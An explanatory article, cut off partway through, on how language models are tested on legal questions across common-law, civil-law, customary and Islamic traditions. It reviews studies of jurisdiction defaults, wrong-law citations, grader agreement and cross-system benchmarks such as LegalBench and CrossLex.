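# Evaluating language models on Arabic, Islamic, customary and civil-law reasoning

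## Legal traditions and how a model's legal answers are tested

A legal question has a right answer only under a particular body of law. Whether a landlord may evict a tenant, or how much of an estate a widow receives, depends on the country, sometimes on the religion of the people involved, and sometimes on when the events took place. People now put such questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers check the answers with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule and, for each question, a reference answer that counts as correct.

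The best-known legal benchmark uses mostly American material. Others draw on the law of Arab states, Islamic law, custom and European-style codes, where an answer that would be right in New York can be wrong. Readers need to know what lawyers in each tradition accept as law, and how they argue from it, to interpret the results of these benchmarks.

### Four kinds of law

Stanford University Press' *Excerpt From Chapter 1 for The Civil Law Tradition*, from a standard introduction to comparative law, defines a legal system as a working set of institutions, procedures and rules, and a legal tradition as a set of old, shared attitudes about how people should make, apply and teach law. The United States alone has fifty-one legal systems, one federal and one for each state. France and Chile share a tradition but have different rules. A model that uses the French code to answer a question about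 Egyptian law may therefore give the wrong answer, even though the code belongs to the right tradition.

Common law is the English and American legal family, in which past court decisions bind later courts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains, a precedent is part of the law, not just good evidence of what the law is. A lower court must follow it even when the judges think the earlier court made a mistake. Lawyers therefore argue about whether two cases are the same in the respects that matter. Suppose a court rules that anyone who receives trust property (property held for someone else's benefit) as a gift, in breach of the trust, must give it back. In a later case, the recipient has already used the property as security for a loan. The later court may "distinguish" the precedent by keeping the old conditions and adding a new one,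 that the recipient has not relied on the gift. This recipient has relied on it, so she keeps the property. The narrower rule must still fit the result of the earlier case.

Civil law is the family of legal systems built on written codes, as in Germany, France, Taiwan and, in part, most Arab states. (In every tradition, lawyers also use "civil" for disputes between private parties, as opposed to criminal cases.) The Robbins Collection's *The Common Law and Civil Law Traditions* describes a civil-law judge as establishing the facts and applying the code, with legislators and scholars shaping the law more than judges do. Legal argument starts from the wording of an article in the code. Where no article fits, the code may specify what the court should use instead. Under Article 1 of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), a court turns to customary law and, failing that, to the rule it would make if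 it were the legislator, following established scholarship and case law.

Earlier judgments matter in these countries too, but in a different way. According to *An Overview of the Egyptian Legal System and Legal Research*, by the Cairo law professor Abdel Wahab (2019), Egyptian precedents are not formally binding, but in practice judges are expected to uphold the principles of the Court of Cassation, the top court for civil, commercial and criminal matters. An Egyptian lawyer would therefore cite that court's rulings, as a model might when answering an Egyptian question. If the model instead treats one trial court's judgment as settling the matter, it has carried over a common-law approach to precedent.

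Customary law consists of rules, often unwritten, that bind a community through accepted practice. Someone who relies on a custom has to show that people follow it and regard it as binding, which is partly a question of fact about the community. State codes often allow judges to apply custom. Under Article 1 of the Egyptian Civil Code, a judge who finds no applicable legislation looks to custom, then to the principles of Islamic law, then to natural law and equity.

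Fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence, the body of rules that jurists derive from the Qur'an, the Prophet's example and other recognised sources, which for Sunni jurists are chiefly scholarly consensus and analogy. In the textbook analogy, the Qur'an prohibits wine, and if it does so because wine intoxicates, other intoxicating drinks are forbidden too. Jurists work within schools, each with its own method, and the four Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) disagree on many points. A school's established position is called a ruling, and a scholar's answer to a particular person's question is called a fatwa. Egypt Justice's *Egypt Law an Overview* likens the methods of Islamic law to those of common law. Both proceed largely from case to case, but authority in fiqh comes from texts and learned jurists rather than courts. Fiqh also covers matters well beyond what courts enforce, such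 as prayer, fasting and diet. It grades acts on a scale from obligatory to forbidden, so the correct answer to a fiqh question can be "valid, but discouraged", a category that state codes rarely include.

### Arabic, Islamic and Arab state law

In most of the Muslim world, statutes modelled on European law replaced the traditional law during the modern era, and fiqh remained in force mainly in "personal status" (marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance). Several other Arab states modelled their legal systems on Egypt's. Egypt's Civil Code of 1948 takes much from the French code, as Abdel Wahab describes, and less from other European codes and from Islamic law, whose influence is greatest in personal status. Article 2 of the constitution, in the text that ICT Policy Africa publishes, makes the principles of Islamic Sharia "the main source of legislation". This provision concerns legislation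 and does not make every ruling in a fiqh manual Egyptian law.

A family dispute shows most easily how the layers fit together. Article 3 of an Egyptian procedural statute, *Law No. 1 of 2000* (translated by the law firm Andersen, 2026), sets the order. The judge first applies the personal status legislation in force. Where that legislation has no provision, the judge applies the prevailing opinion of the Hanafi school, so a Maliki ruling would be wrong, however well sourced. The exception is for non-Muslim Egyptians who share a sect and denomination and whose community had its own organised judicial bodies up to the end of 1955. The judge applies their religious law, as long as it does not conflict with public order. Spouses from different churches fall outside this exception. Couples could therefore ask a model the same question in the same Arabic words and need answers based on different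 sources of law.

Lebanon recognises eighteen religious communities and leaves family law to them. Turkey, a mostly Muslim country outside the Arab world, adopted the Swiss civil code in the early twentieth century. Saudi Arabia and Yemen took less from Western law than most Arab countries.

"Arabic" refers to a language, "Islamic" to a religious jurisprudence, and "Arab state law" to the law that a particular government enforces. A question about a commercial lease in Kuwait belongs to Arab state law and may have nothing to do with fiqh. An Indonesian's question about fasting is Islamic but not Arabic. A Maronite couple's separation in Beirut falls under Arab state law, which sends it to a Christian court. A good score on an Arabic-language test of religious knowledge is weak evidence of how well a model would answer any of these questions.

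### Three ways to be wrong

A shopkeeper in Cairo might ask a model whether he may withhold rent until the landlord repairs the roof. The model can answer from the wrong body of rules, such as New York landlord-tenant law. It can answer from Egyptian law but pick the wrong rule, perhaps an article on sales or one that parliament has since replaced. Or it can find the right article and misapply it by overlooking a condition or miscounting a notice period.

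A model may apply the wrong body of rules because models often answer under a particular country's law when the user names no country. Wang and Suresh (2026) found this in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, using questions in English and Chinese. A model can also make this error within one country, by applying fiqh to a company dispute or a civil code to a divorce.

The clearest evidence of models choosing the wrong rule within the right body of law comes from China, which replaced a set of older statutes with a single Civil Code in 2021. The law in force when the relevant events happened usually governs, so a court deciding a case in 2023 may have to apply a repealed statute. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024 and tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and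 Gemini 3.1 Pro, on samples of them. (All three companies have since released newer generations.) The score was the number of provisions that both the court and the model chose, in the right version, divided by the number that either chose. With reasoning switched on or set high, every model scored above 0.70 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the old statutes. Most of the errors were citations of the new code where an old statute governed.

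Lack of knowledge does not explain the low scores on old-law cases well. When Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked whether it came from the code or an earlier statute, accuracy was between 0.88 and 1.00, and on abstract questions about which version applies it was above 0.80. These quizzes had only 50 and 16 questions, but the gap between their scores and those on old-law cases is large. A brief hint about temporal law raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from under 0.15 to almost 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6's only rose from under 0.03 to a little over 0.1. A model can therefore answer questions about a rule correctly and still fail to apply it to a case, a problem that a test of legal knowledge alone would have missed.

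Misapplication is what most people picture when they think of bad legal reasoning, and researchers have studied it mainly on American material.

### LegalBench and its four steps

American law schools teach students to answer a problem in four steps: issue, rule, application, conclusion. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) proposed building a benchmark around these steps, and said they were using American law as a typical common-law system. The full version, *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), collected 162 tasks from 36 sources, many of them written by lawyers, and tested 20 models of the time. The vocabulary has outlasted the scores, which are now out of date.

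The paper's example shows the steps. Amy sues a company in an American federal court, which needs to know the company's "principal place of business". The company sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida.

- The issue is where the principal place of business lies.
- The rule comes from a Supreme Court case: it is the place from which senior officers direct the company.
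- Application means connecting the facts to that rule. The chief executive and the board are senior officers, and they work in California.
- The conclusion is California.

LegalBench tests the steps separately. In an issue task, the model reads a post from a legal-advice forum and decides whether it raises, for instance, a question of welfare law. In a rule task, it may have to state the four requirements for a class action in federal court. In a conclusion task, it is given the rule and some facts and is scored only on the outcome. For application, graders read the model's explanation and look for five kinds of error: misstating the rule, misstating the facts, asserting the wrong outcome, faulty logic and faulty arithmetic. They also check whether the explanation contains any analysis. Suppose the question is whether the Uniform Commercial Code, the American statute on sales of goods, governs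 Alice's sale of her bike to Bob. The answer "The Code governs it" is correct but contains no analysis; adding "because a bike is a good" supplies it.

For Arab and Islamic questions, the main gap in this scheme is that it has no step for deciding which law applies, and LegalBench mostly settles that in the question. One task asks whether a contract falls under the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law, but both are American and the prompt explains the difference. The tasks are all in English, lean heavily towards American law and contracts, and leave out questions on which, as Guha and colleagues put it, "reasonable minds may differ". They acknowledge these limits and argue that the framework extends to other countries' law. That seems right for codes, since an article can take the place of a case. Fiqh is harder because the rule step may produce four sound rulings from four different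 schools.

### What each test format can show

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark, because a program can do it and nobody disputes the result. But a model that guesses will, on average, get a quarter of the questions right with four options and half with two, and 112 of LegalBench's 162 tasks have only two possible answers. The format also doesn't show how the model reached its answer. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) gave five models, the newest of which was GPT-4o, 175 multiple-choice questions on American civil procedure. They supplied the relevant rules with each question and had the models write out their reasoning. When they read 120 of these reasoning chains by hand, they needed one category for correct conclusions from false premises and another for correct conclusions from incomplete premises.

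A correct multiple-choice answer reveals less about a model's reasoning when several bodies of law could apply. Egyptian and American law both usually require a seller who fails to deliver to pay damages, so a model can reason entirely from American contract law and still answer a question about Egyptian law correctly. Question-writers can guard against this by including an option that would be correct only under the foreign rule. If a model picks that option, they can tell it used the foreign rule.

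Open answers reveal much more. They show which law the model names, what it leaves out, and whether it abstains (declines to answer because it is unsure). They are also harder to grade, because experts or a model judge must read every one. A model judge is a language model that compares the answer with the reference. Mishra and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and it caught roughly 84 to 91 percent of the faulty premises that human readers had marked, though it often put them in the wrong category.

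A third format gives the model the facts of a real case and asks for the verdict, or for the articles the court relied on. The reference answer then comes from a judge rather than a question-writer. The prompt must leave out the court's reasoning, which would give the answer away, so Huang and colleagues removed it. Published judgments may have been in a model's training data, so a correct verdict could be partly memory. A verdict is also only one court's decision on the evidence it had, and in a civil-law country it applies the law but is not a source of it, so a model that reaches a different verdict is not always wrong about the law.

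Any of these formats can include or omit the legal text. If the prompt contains the governing article, the test-maker has already chosen the body of rules and usually the rule, so the score mostly measures application. Without the text, the model has to choose the body of rules, find the rule and apply it, and a wrong answer could come from any of these steps. Running the same questions both ways is the most informative design, because a much higher score with the text shows that the model's difficulty was in finding the rule.

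### Measuring agreement between graders

Open answers raise the question of whether two graders would give the same mark. The plain percentage of matching marks misleads, because graders agree on some answers by luck, and they do so more often when one mark is much commoner than the other. If two graders each marked 95 percent of answers correct entirely at random, they would still agree about 90.5 percent of the time, as Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show with an example of the same form. An agreement coefficient takes the luck out. The usual one for two graders is Cohen's kappa:

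kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each mark 70 of 100 answers correct, and give the same mark on 88. Observed agreement is 0.88. By chance, both would mark an answer correct with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and incorrect with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.71, so the graders achieved 71 percent of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose and also works with more than two graders and with missing marks.

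Kappa drops when nearly all the answers fall into one category, even if the graders rarely disagree. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) therefore warns against comparing kappa values across studies. A high kappa also does not mean that the graders are right. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Two graders who trained only in Hanafi fiqh might reach a kappa of 1 while marking down every sound Maliki answer.

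## Which country's law a model assumes when none is named

People often leave the country out of a legal question. A tenant who types "how much notice does my landlord have to give me?" knows where the flat is and may not think to mention it. The model can ask which country the tenant means, compare several countries, keep to general principles, or answer under one country's law. If it does the last without naming the country, the tenant may never notice when the answer is based on the wrong country's law.

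### Sixty questions with no country

Wang and Suresh ran the most direct test of this choice. They wrote 60 short prompts on public rules and services that differ between countries, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and took out the names of countries, statutes and agencies. Each prompt had an English and a Mandarin Chinese version. Seven models answered: GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B from American developers, and DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B from Chinese ones. (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since.)

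The study also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that a chatbot's operator gives the model before the user's question. The three conditions were no system prompt, an instruction to be a helpful assistant and answer concisely, and an instruction to give only the single best answer. Sixty prompts, seven models, two languages and three conditions make 2,520 answers.

A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model wrote each answer, labelled the answers by the country whose rules they mainly used. An answer that mentioned the IRS, the American tax agency, counted as American even if it never named the United States. Wang and Suresh used a person because a model judge might make the same assumptions as the models under test. A second annotator relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83.3 percent of them (Cohen's kappa 0.78), which is good for this kind of judgement.

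The table gives the percentage of answers in each category, for the conditions with no system prompt and with the single-answer instruction.

| System prompt | Developers | Language of question | US law | Chinese law | Another country | Several countries | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None | American | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
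| None | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Single answer | American | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Single answer | American | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| Single answer | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Single answer | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

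To measure how much the language matters, Wang and Suresh subtract one share from another:

China gap = (share of answers to Chinese questions that use Chinese law) − (share of answers to English questions that use Chinese law)

US gap = (share of answers to English questions that use US law) − (share of answers to Chinese questions that use US law)

For American models with no system prompt, the China gap is 42.9 − 0.4 = 42.5 percentage points. To see how much this depended on the choice of models and prompts, Wang and Suresh randomly resampled both 5,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting gaps ran from 17.1 to 65.0 points. The range is wide partly because there were only four American models. But both gaps and their ranges are above zero in every condition for both groups of developers, and the direction is the same in each of the seven models.

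A model that used American law for every question in both languages would have a US gap of zero, and so would a model that never used it. The gaps can therefore be interpreted only alongside the shares in the table.

### What the default follows

On these figures, the common claim that language models default to American law is true mainly for questions in English. When the question was in Chinese, American models hardly ever used US law, with or without the single-answer instruction. Chinese models answering in English used US law about twice as often as Chinese law, so the developer's nationality matters less than one might expect.

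Even in English, the models used US law in only a minority of answers until the system prompt instructed them to give a single answer. With no system prompt, about 70 percent of the American models' English answers compared countries or stayed general. With the single-answer instruction, all seven models together used US law for 74.5 percent of English questions and Chinese law for 53.3 percent of Chinese ones. This is a concern for test writers because multiple-choice questions also require a single answer, and if a question doesn't name a country, a model may apply the law associated with the question's language.

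The instruction had a weaker effect in Chinese. With it, Chinese models answering Chinese questions used Chinese law less often (46.1 percent, down from 61.7) and gave general answers much more often. Asking for one answer evidently does not always lead a model to choose one country, at least when the prompt is only a noun phrase that a short definition can answer.

Wang and Suresh list several possible reasons why the language has this effect, but say that their audit cannot separate them. American institutions appear in English web text more than any others, so a model may associate "income tax" with the IRS. The people who rated answers during training may have preferred American examples. A provider may add hidden instructions about the user's region, or the translated prompts may not mean quite the same thing as the originals.

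Hidden localisation can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers ran Llama and the two Qwen models on their own machines, where no provider could add an instruction, and found the same pattern. Translation is harder to rule out. The Chinese prompts are in simplified characters, which mainland China uses and Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly don't. The prompt on challenging administrative decisions also contains the term in the title of the mainland statute (*xingzheng fuyi*), where Taiwan's statute has a different word. Some of the apparent effect of Chinese may therefore come from mainland Chinese legal vocabulary.

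The labels don't distinguish an answer that opens with "In the United States" from one that applies American rules without saying so, although only the second is likely to mislead. There is also no separate label for an answer that asks which country the user means. The audit therefore shows which country's law a model assumes, but gives little indication of how often a user would be misinformed about the law that applies to them.

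### American assumptions in real questions

The questions people ask chatbots contain clues to the country, such as a currency or the name of a benefit, and few are bare topics like "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". For *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 English queries from people's conversations with chatbots and scored the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on several criteria, including US bias.

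For scoring, a question counts as American only if it contains an explicit cue, such as a US state or Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. If there is no cue for any country, an answer fails when it treats American regulators, dollar limits or legal concepts as if they applied everywhere. The listed concepts include "at-will employment", the American rule that an employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason. The answer passes if it says prominently that the information is American or tells the user to check local rules. If the question contains a cue for another country, such as the NHS, the answer should use that country's framework. In one example, a user asks whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the answer immediately names the IRS and the US Department of Agriculture.

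Without web search, GPT-5.4 failed on 4.9 percent of factual queries, Claude on 10.6 percent and Gemini on 14.2 percent. The rates were slightly lower for queries that called for analysis or advice. All these rates are well below Wang and Suresh's 29.2 percent, but they measure something different, because Ceron and colleagues don't count an American answer as a failure if it is labelled as American. Only 247 of their queries are legal, and many of the rest ("Foods high in protein") have much the same answer everywhere. The failure rate is probably higher for legal questions that name no country.

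Web search helped only Gemini, whose failure rate on factual queries fell to 9.1 percent. Claude's roughly doubled, to 21.0 percent, and GPT-5.4's rose to 8.0 percent. This may be because English queries bring back American pages, though Ceron and colleagues did not test that explanation.

None of these rates is precise. Two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, and their agreement on US bias was low, with a kappa of 0.28 that rose to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. The model judge that produced the published rates, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the human label 83 percent of the time on a sample of only 31 answers. Claude's jump with search is large enough to take seriously, but a difference of two or three points between models is too small.

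### Asking for the country, or stating it

Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask which country the user means whenever a question depends on national rules. If it has to answer before it knows, they want it to compare a few countries briefly or state at the start which one it has assumed. They also acknowledge that a chatbot that keeps asking questions is tiresome, and that a newcomer may not know the terms it is asking about.

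*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. An answer fails if it gives one deadline for everywhere or refuses to discuss housing law. A passing answer explains the usual steps for requesting repairs, then asks for the tenant's location and the date of the notice before it states any deadline. In the system described in *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and Huang, 2025), users select their location first, and the software then prompts them for other missing facts before giving its analysis.

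Stating which country's law an answer assumes takes less of the user's time than asking which country they mean. A user in the assumed country spends a second reading the statement, and a user elsewhere is warned that the answer may not apply. The warning only works if people notice it, so asking seems better where a mistake could make someone miss a deadline or lose a home. Wang and Suresh tested neither remedy and call for studies of whether these remedies help users spot a mismatch.

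A user's location does not always determine which country's law applies. Under Article 17 of the Egyptian Civil Code, inheritance follows the national law of the person who died. If a Jordanian dies in Cairo, an Egyptian court starts from Jordanian law, so a model that asked only for the family's location would start from the wrong law.

### When the model knows the place

Naming the country also doesn't help if a model is unreliable on that country's law. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) measured how much this reliability varies by place. They took 100 problems about housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic from an online legal-advice forum, and removed anything that revealed the location. They then gave each problem to three models as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn, and asked for an answer, a relevant legal provision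 and a summary of that provision. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and checked the summaries.

The models got something wrong in 45 percent of responses for Los Angeles, 55 percent for London and 61 percent for Sydney. These figures include small slips, such as the right rule with the wrong subsection number. The rates for major errors alone were 24, 37 and 46 percent, a wider gap between the cities. The models almost never made up a statute (0.5 percent of responses). When they erred, they usually cited a real one but got the provision or its contents wrong. For example, when asked what happens in Sydney if a defendant flees before trial, one model cited a section about appeals by offenders whose parole has been revoked.

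The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, so the error rates are out of date, though the ranking of the cities may be less so. Curran and colleagues suspect that models are less reliable on the law of smaller places because people write less about it online. The Sydney answers fit that: 39 percent of responses citing the Fair Work Act, which covers all of Australia, contained an error, compared with all 32 responses citing the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales. This is still a conjecture, because the study covered only three cities, all English-speaking. The problems also came from a largely American forum, and American users may tend to ask about things that American law deals with neatly.

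A small study suggests that the same unevenness extends to Arab law. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three free models which article of a data-protection law governs a given matter. Each question named either the European Union's GDPR or its Saudi counterpart and was asked in both Arabic and English. The models found the right article for 94 to 100 percent of the direct questions on the GDPR and 7 to 40 percent of those on the Saudi law. The language of the question made little consistent difference.

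Together with Wang and Suresh's audit, this suggests that language matters most when the model has to choose which law to apply, and that the model's knowledge of that law matters most once the user has named it. Alrajeh used free accounts with usage limits, so the study collected only 372 of its 720 planned answers, including just 55 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap between the two laws is far too large for the missing answers to explain, but they could easily hide a modest effect of language.

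### Why Arabic is a harder case

A question written in Arabic does not by itself show which country's law applies, because Arabic is an official language of more than twenty states, each with its own legislation. A model that always assumed Egypt, the most populous of them, would be wrong for roughly three in four Arabic speakers. By contrast, a model that assumes mainland China when a question is in simplified Chinese will usually be right, because most people who write that way live there.

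Test-writers make a similar mistake. Keleg (2025), in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, criticises treating Arabs as one culture and gives examples from existing Arabic datasets. In one, the only accepted answer to what a man should wear to a family gathering is a jellabiya and ghutra (a robe and headscarf), which suits parts of the Gulf but not most other places. In another, the statement that men and women can sit together in cafés in Arab culture is marked false. A question about "Arab" labour or tenancy law would have the same flaw, although a court in each country could say exactly what the right answer was.

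When a legal question in Arabic names no country, a model might fall back on at least three sets of rules: the law of one Arab state, Islamic rules in general, or American law. The closest evidence on Islamic rules comes from finance. *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses 304 questions that each have one correct answer under Islamic finance standards and a different one under Western regulations. For a late loan payment, for example, the Islamic standard calls for a penalty that goes to charity, while the American rule calls for late fees and interest. Each question also has two wrong answers, one in the Islamic style and one in the Western style.

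When asked in English with no hint about the user, Claude Opus 4.5 chose an Islamic answer 84 percent of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 41 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 28 percent. The nine other models, all smaller, did so less than 20 percent of the time. Switching to Arabic raised the three larger models' shares by 10 to 54 percentage points. Arabic therefore seems to push models towards Islamic rules, even though many Arabic speakers are Christian or use conventional banks. These results are only a hint about legal questions, because the models were choosing between rival sets of financial rules, not the laws of particular states.

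Telling the models in English where the user lived also raised the share of Islamic answers, on average by 24 points for "I live in Riyadh", 22 for Tehran and 16 for Cairo. Iran permits only Islamic banking, while Saudi Arabia also licenses conventional banks, so answers based on the regulations should have differed between Tehran and Riyadh. The models seem to have treated the city as a sign of the user's religion.

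Models may also distinguish less between countries in Arabic than in English, even when the prompt names one. In *The Alignment Veto*, a 2025 paper on cultural questions, models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 percent of questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5 percent in English. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same holds for law, but if it does, naming the country would help users less in Arabic than in English.

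### What an Arabic audit would need

No one appears to have published an Arabic version of Wang and Suresh's audit as of early December 2026, and they list Arabic as future work. Existing legal tests tend to tell the model which country's law applies. *ALARB* (2025), an Arabic test built on court cases, tells the model that the case is Saudi, and *LEXam* (2025), a set of Swiss law exams, tells it to assume Swiss law.

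An audit could reuse the basic design, asking about the same topics in Arabic and English, without naming a country, under the same three system prompts. Existing material could supply more specific questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, describes 200 expert-written questions on United Arab Emirates law, and *Parameter Efficient Fine Tuning Llama 3.1 for Answering Arabic Legal Questions* (2026) draws on 18 Jordanian laws. The audit could remove the country from such questions and check whether the model still answers under Emirati or Jordanian law.

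The wording would need more care than it did in Chinese, because Arab states have different names for the same institutions. The top civil court is *mahkamat al-naqd* in Egypt, *mahkamat al-tamyiz* in Jordan and *mahkamat al-ta'qib* in Tunisia, so a prompt about appeals could identify a country by accident. Lawyers from several countries should check every prompt for such clues. Asking the same question in formal, Egyptian, Gulf and Moroccan Arabic would also show whether models infer jurisdiction from dialect. That would be a mistake, since an Egyptian working in Riyadh needs Saudi labour law. Keleg points out that many Arabic speakers also use English or French with technology, which is a reason to add a French version.

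The labels would also have to change. Each Arab state needs its own label, and there should be others for Islamic rules with no state attached and for answers about "Arab countries" in general. Many Arab codes borrow from Egypt's, so a rule given without a statute or court may fit several countries equally well, and annotators should be able to record that. Two more labels would fill the gaps in the original scheme, one for questions about which country the user means and one for answers with an explicit assumption about the country.

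Measuring the gap separately for each country can understate a shift toward the laws of Arab states. If switching from English to Arabic raised the use of Egyptian, Saudi and Emirati law by 12 points each, each country's gap would look modest, although the combined rise would be 36 points. An audit should therefore report one gap for all Arab states together, then show how the answers divide among them. If nearly all applied Egyptian law, people in the other countries would get Egyptian law by default, whereas users would find the errors harder to predict if the country varied from one answer to the next.

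Family law would need separate treatment because the country alone often doesn't determine the answer, as with divorce in Egypt and Lebanon. An annotator could record the religion and legal school that a model assumes separately from the country. A model that asks for the country but then assumes, without saying so, that the couple is Muslim would then not get full marks.

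## Matching the same facts to different legal systems

A model can give the wrong country's rule even when the question names the country. To measure this, a test has to change only the country and keep the rest of the question the same. Otherwise a model might score better on French law than on Polish law only because the French questions were easier.

*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how large that problem can be. It sets models the same tasks on court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, but the decisions differ from country to country, and many of them contain the answer. A decision of France's Cour de cassation, for example, opens with the name of the court. A keyword search without a language model identified the type of French court 84 percent of the time and the form of a Dutch document 96 percent of the time. Always giving the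 most common answer would have scored 33 and 50 percent, respectively. Differences in scores between countries therefore partly reflect how their courts lay out documents.

Comparative lawyers avoid this by starting from a practical problem and asking how each legal system solves it, a method they call functionalism. Curran and colleagues used it to compare Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied it in *CROSSLEX* to systems that are further apart. They produced 385 fact patterns that mention no country and asked 17 models what follows from them under the law of China, California and Germany. Their benchmark, CrossLex, has 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. CrossLex always names the legal system, whereas Wang and Suresh left the model to guess the country.

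### One purchase under three laws

In Yang and colleagues' example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership.

Under Article 145 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020), the contract is normally valid only if the minor's legal representative, usually a parent, consents or later ratifies it. Sections 107 and 108 of Germany's civil code, the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, have much the same rule. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code* (2025), the decision is instead the minor's. A minor can make a contract as an adult can, but section 6710 allows them to cancel it before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards.

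The two codes differ in their details. If the seller asks the parents to ratify and they don't reply, their silence counts as refusal after two weeks in Germany and after 30 days in China, so after three weeks only the Chinese contract can still be ratified. China also upholds a purchase that suits the minor's age and intelligence, so a cheap membership may be binding without the parents' consent. It treats a 16-year-old who lives mainly on their own wages as an adult. Germany has an exception for things a minor has fully paid for with pocket money, but European Consumer Centre Germany's *Contracts with minors* explains that the exception doesn't cover a subscription with regular payments.

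A model could have learned all of this and still attribute the two-week limit to China, which is the kind of error CrossLex is meant to detect.

### Building the questions

For each of the 55 issues, Yang and colleagues recorded the rule, the expected outcome and the supporting provisions in all three systems. They listed typical mistakes to use as wrong options, such as applying one system's rule in another. They also listed words to leave out because they would reveal the country. They then varied the facts to create seven fact patterns per issue, designing some so that the three systems reach different outcomes.

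Qwen-3.6-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote the questions and answer options. Three other models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) answered each question without seeing the intended answer. A question passed only if all three gave the same answer and cited provisions that matched the recorded sources. Two legally trained reviewers then independently checked each question that passed and could accept, revise or reject it. The paper's account of this stage doesn't include the reviewers' agreement rate.

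The questions come in three formats:

- The single-system task names one legal system and asks which outcome follows from the facts.
- In the combination task, every option gives an outcome for all three systems, and the model has to pick the option that has all three right.
- In the matching task, the model gets a pool of possible outcomes and assigns one to each system. The main score counts an answer only if all three assignments are right.

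The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of the 17 models on the one-fifth of questions that Yang and colleagues reserved for testing. The last three columns show how often each model assigned the right outcome to each legal system in the matching task.

| Model | Single system | Combination | Matching, all three | China | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
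| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 89.9 | 94.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 78.0 | 88.1 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8 | 86.6 | 30.4 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 42.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 89.2 | 12.1 | 37.9 | 41.2 | 34.3 |

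These were current models when the paper appeared in August 2026, apart from Llama and Qwen3-8B, which were already old.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models often know the rules but fail to attach each one to the right legal system, a failure they call a "binding gap". How well the scores support this conclusion depends on why the first two columns are so high and why the third is so low.

### Why the first two scores are so high

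The filter is one reason, because questions on which three strong models disagreed were rewritten or dropped, and the hardest questions are the most likely to divide models. GPT-5.6 therefore scored 99.6 percent on questions that its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had already answered in agreement with two other models. That score is weak evidence of how often GPT-5.6 would be right on an unscreened German contract question. The questions aren't trivial, though, since Qwen3-8B got almost a fifth of them wrong.

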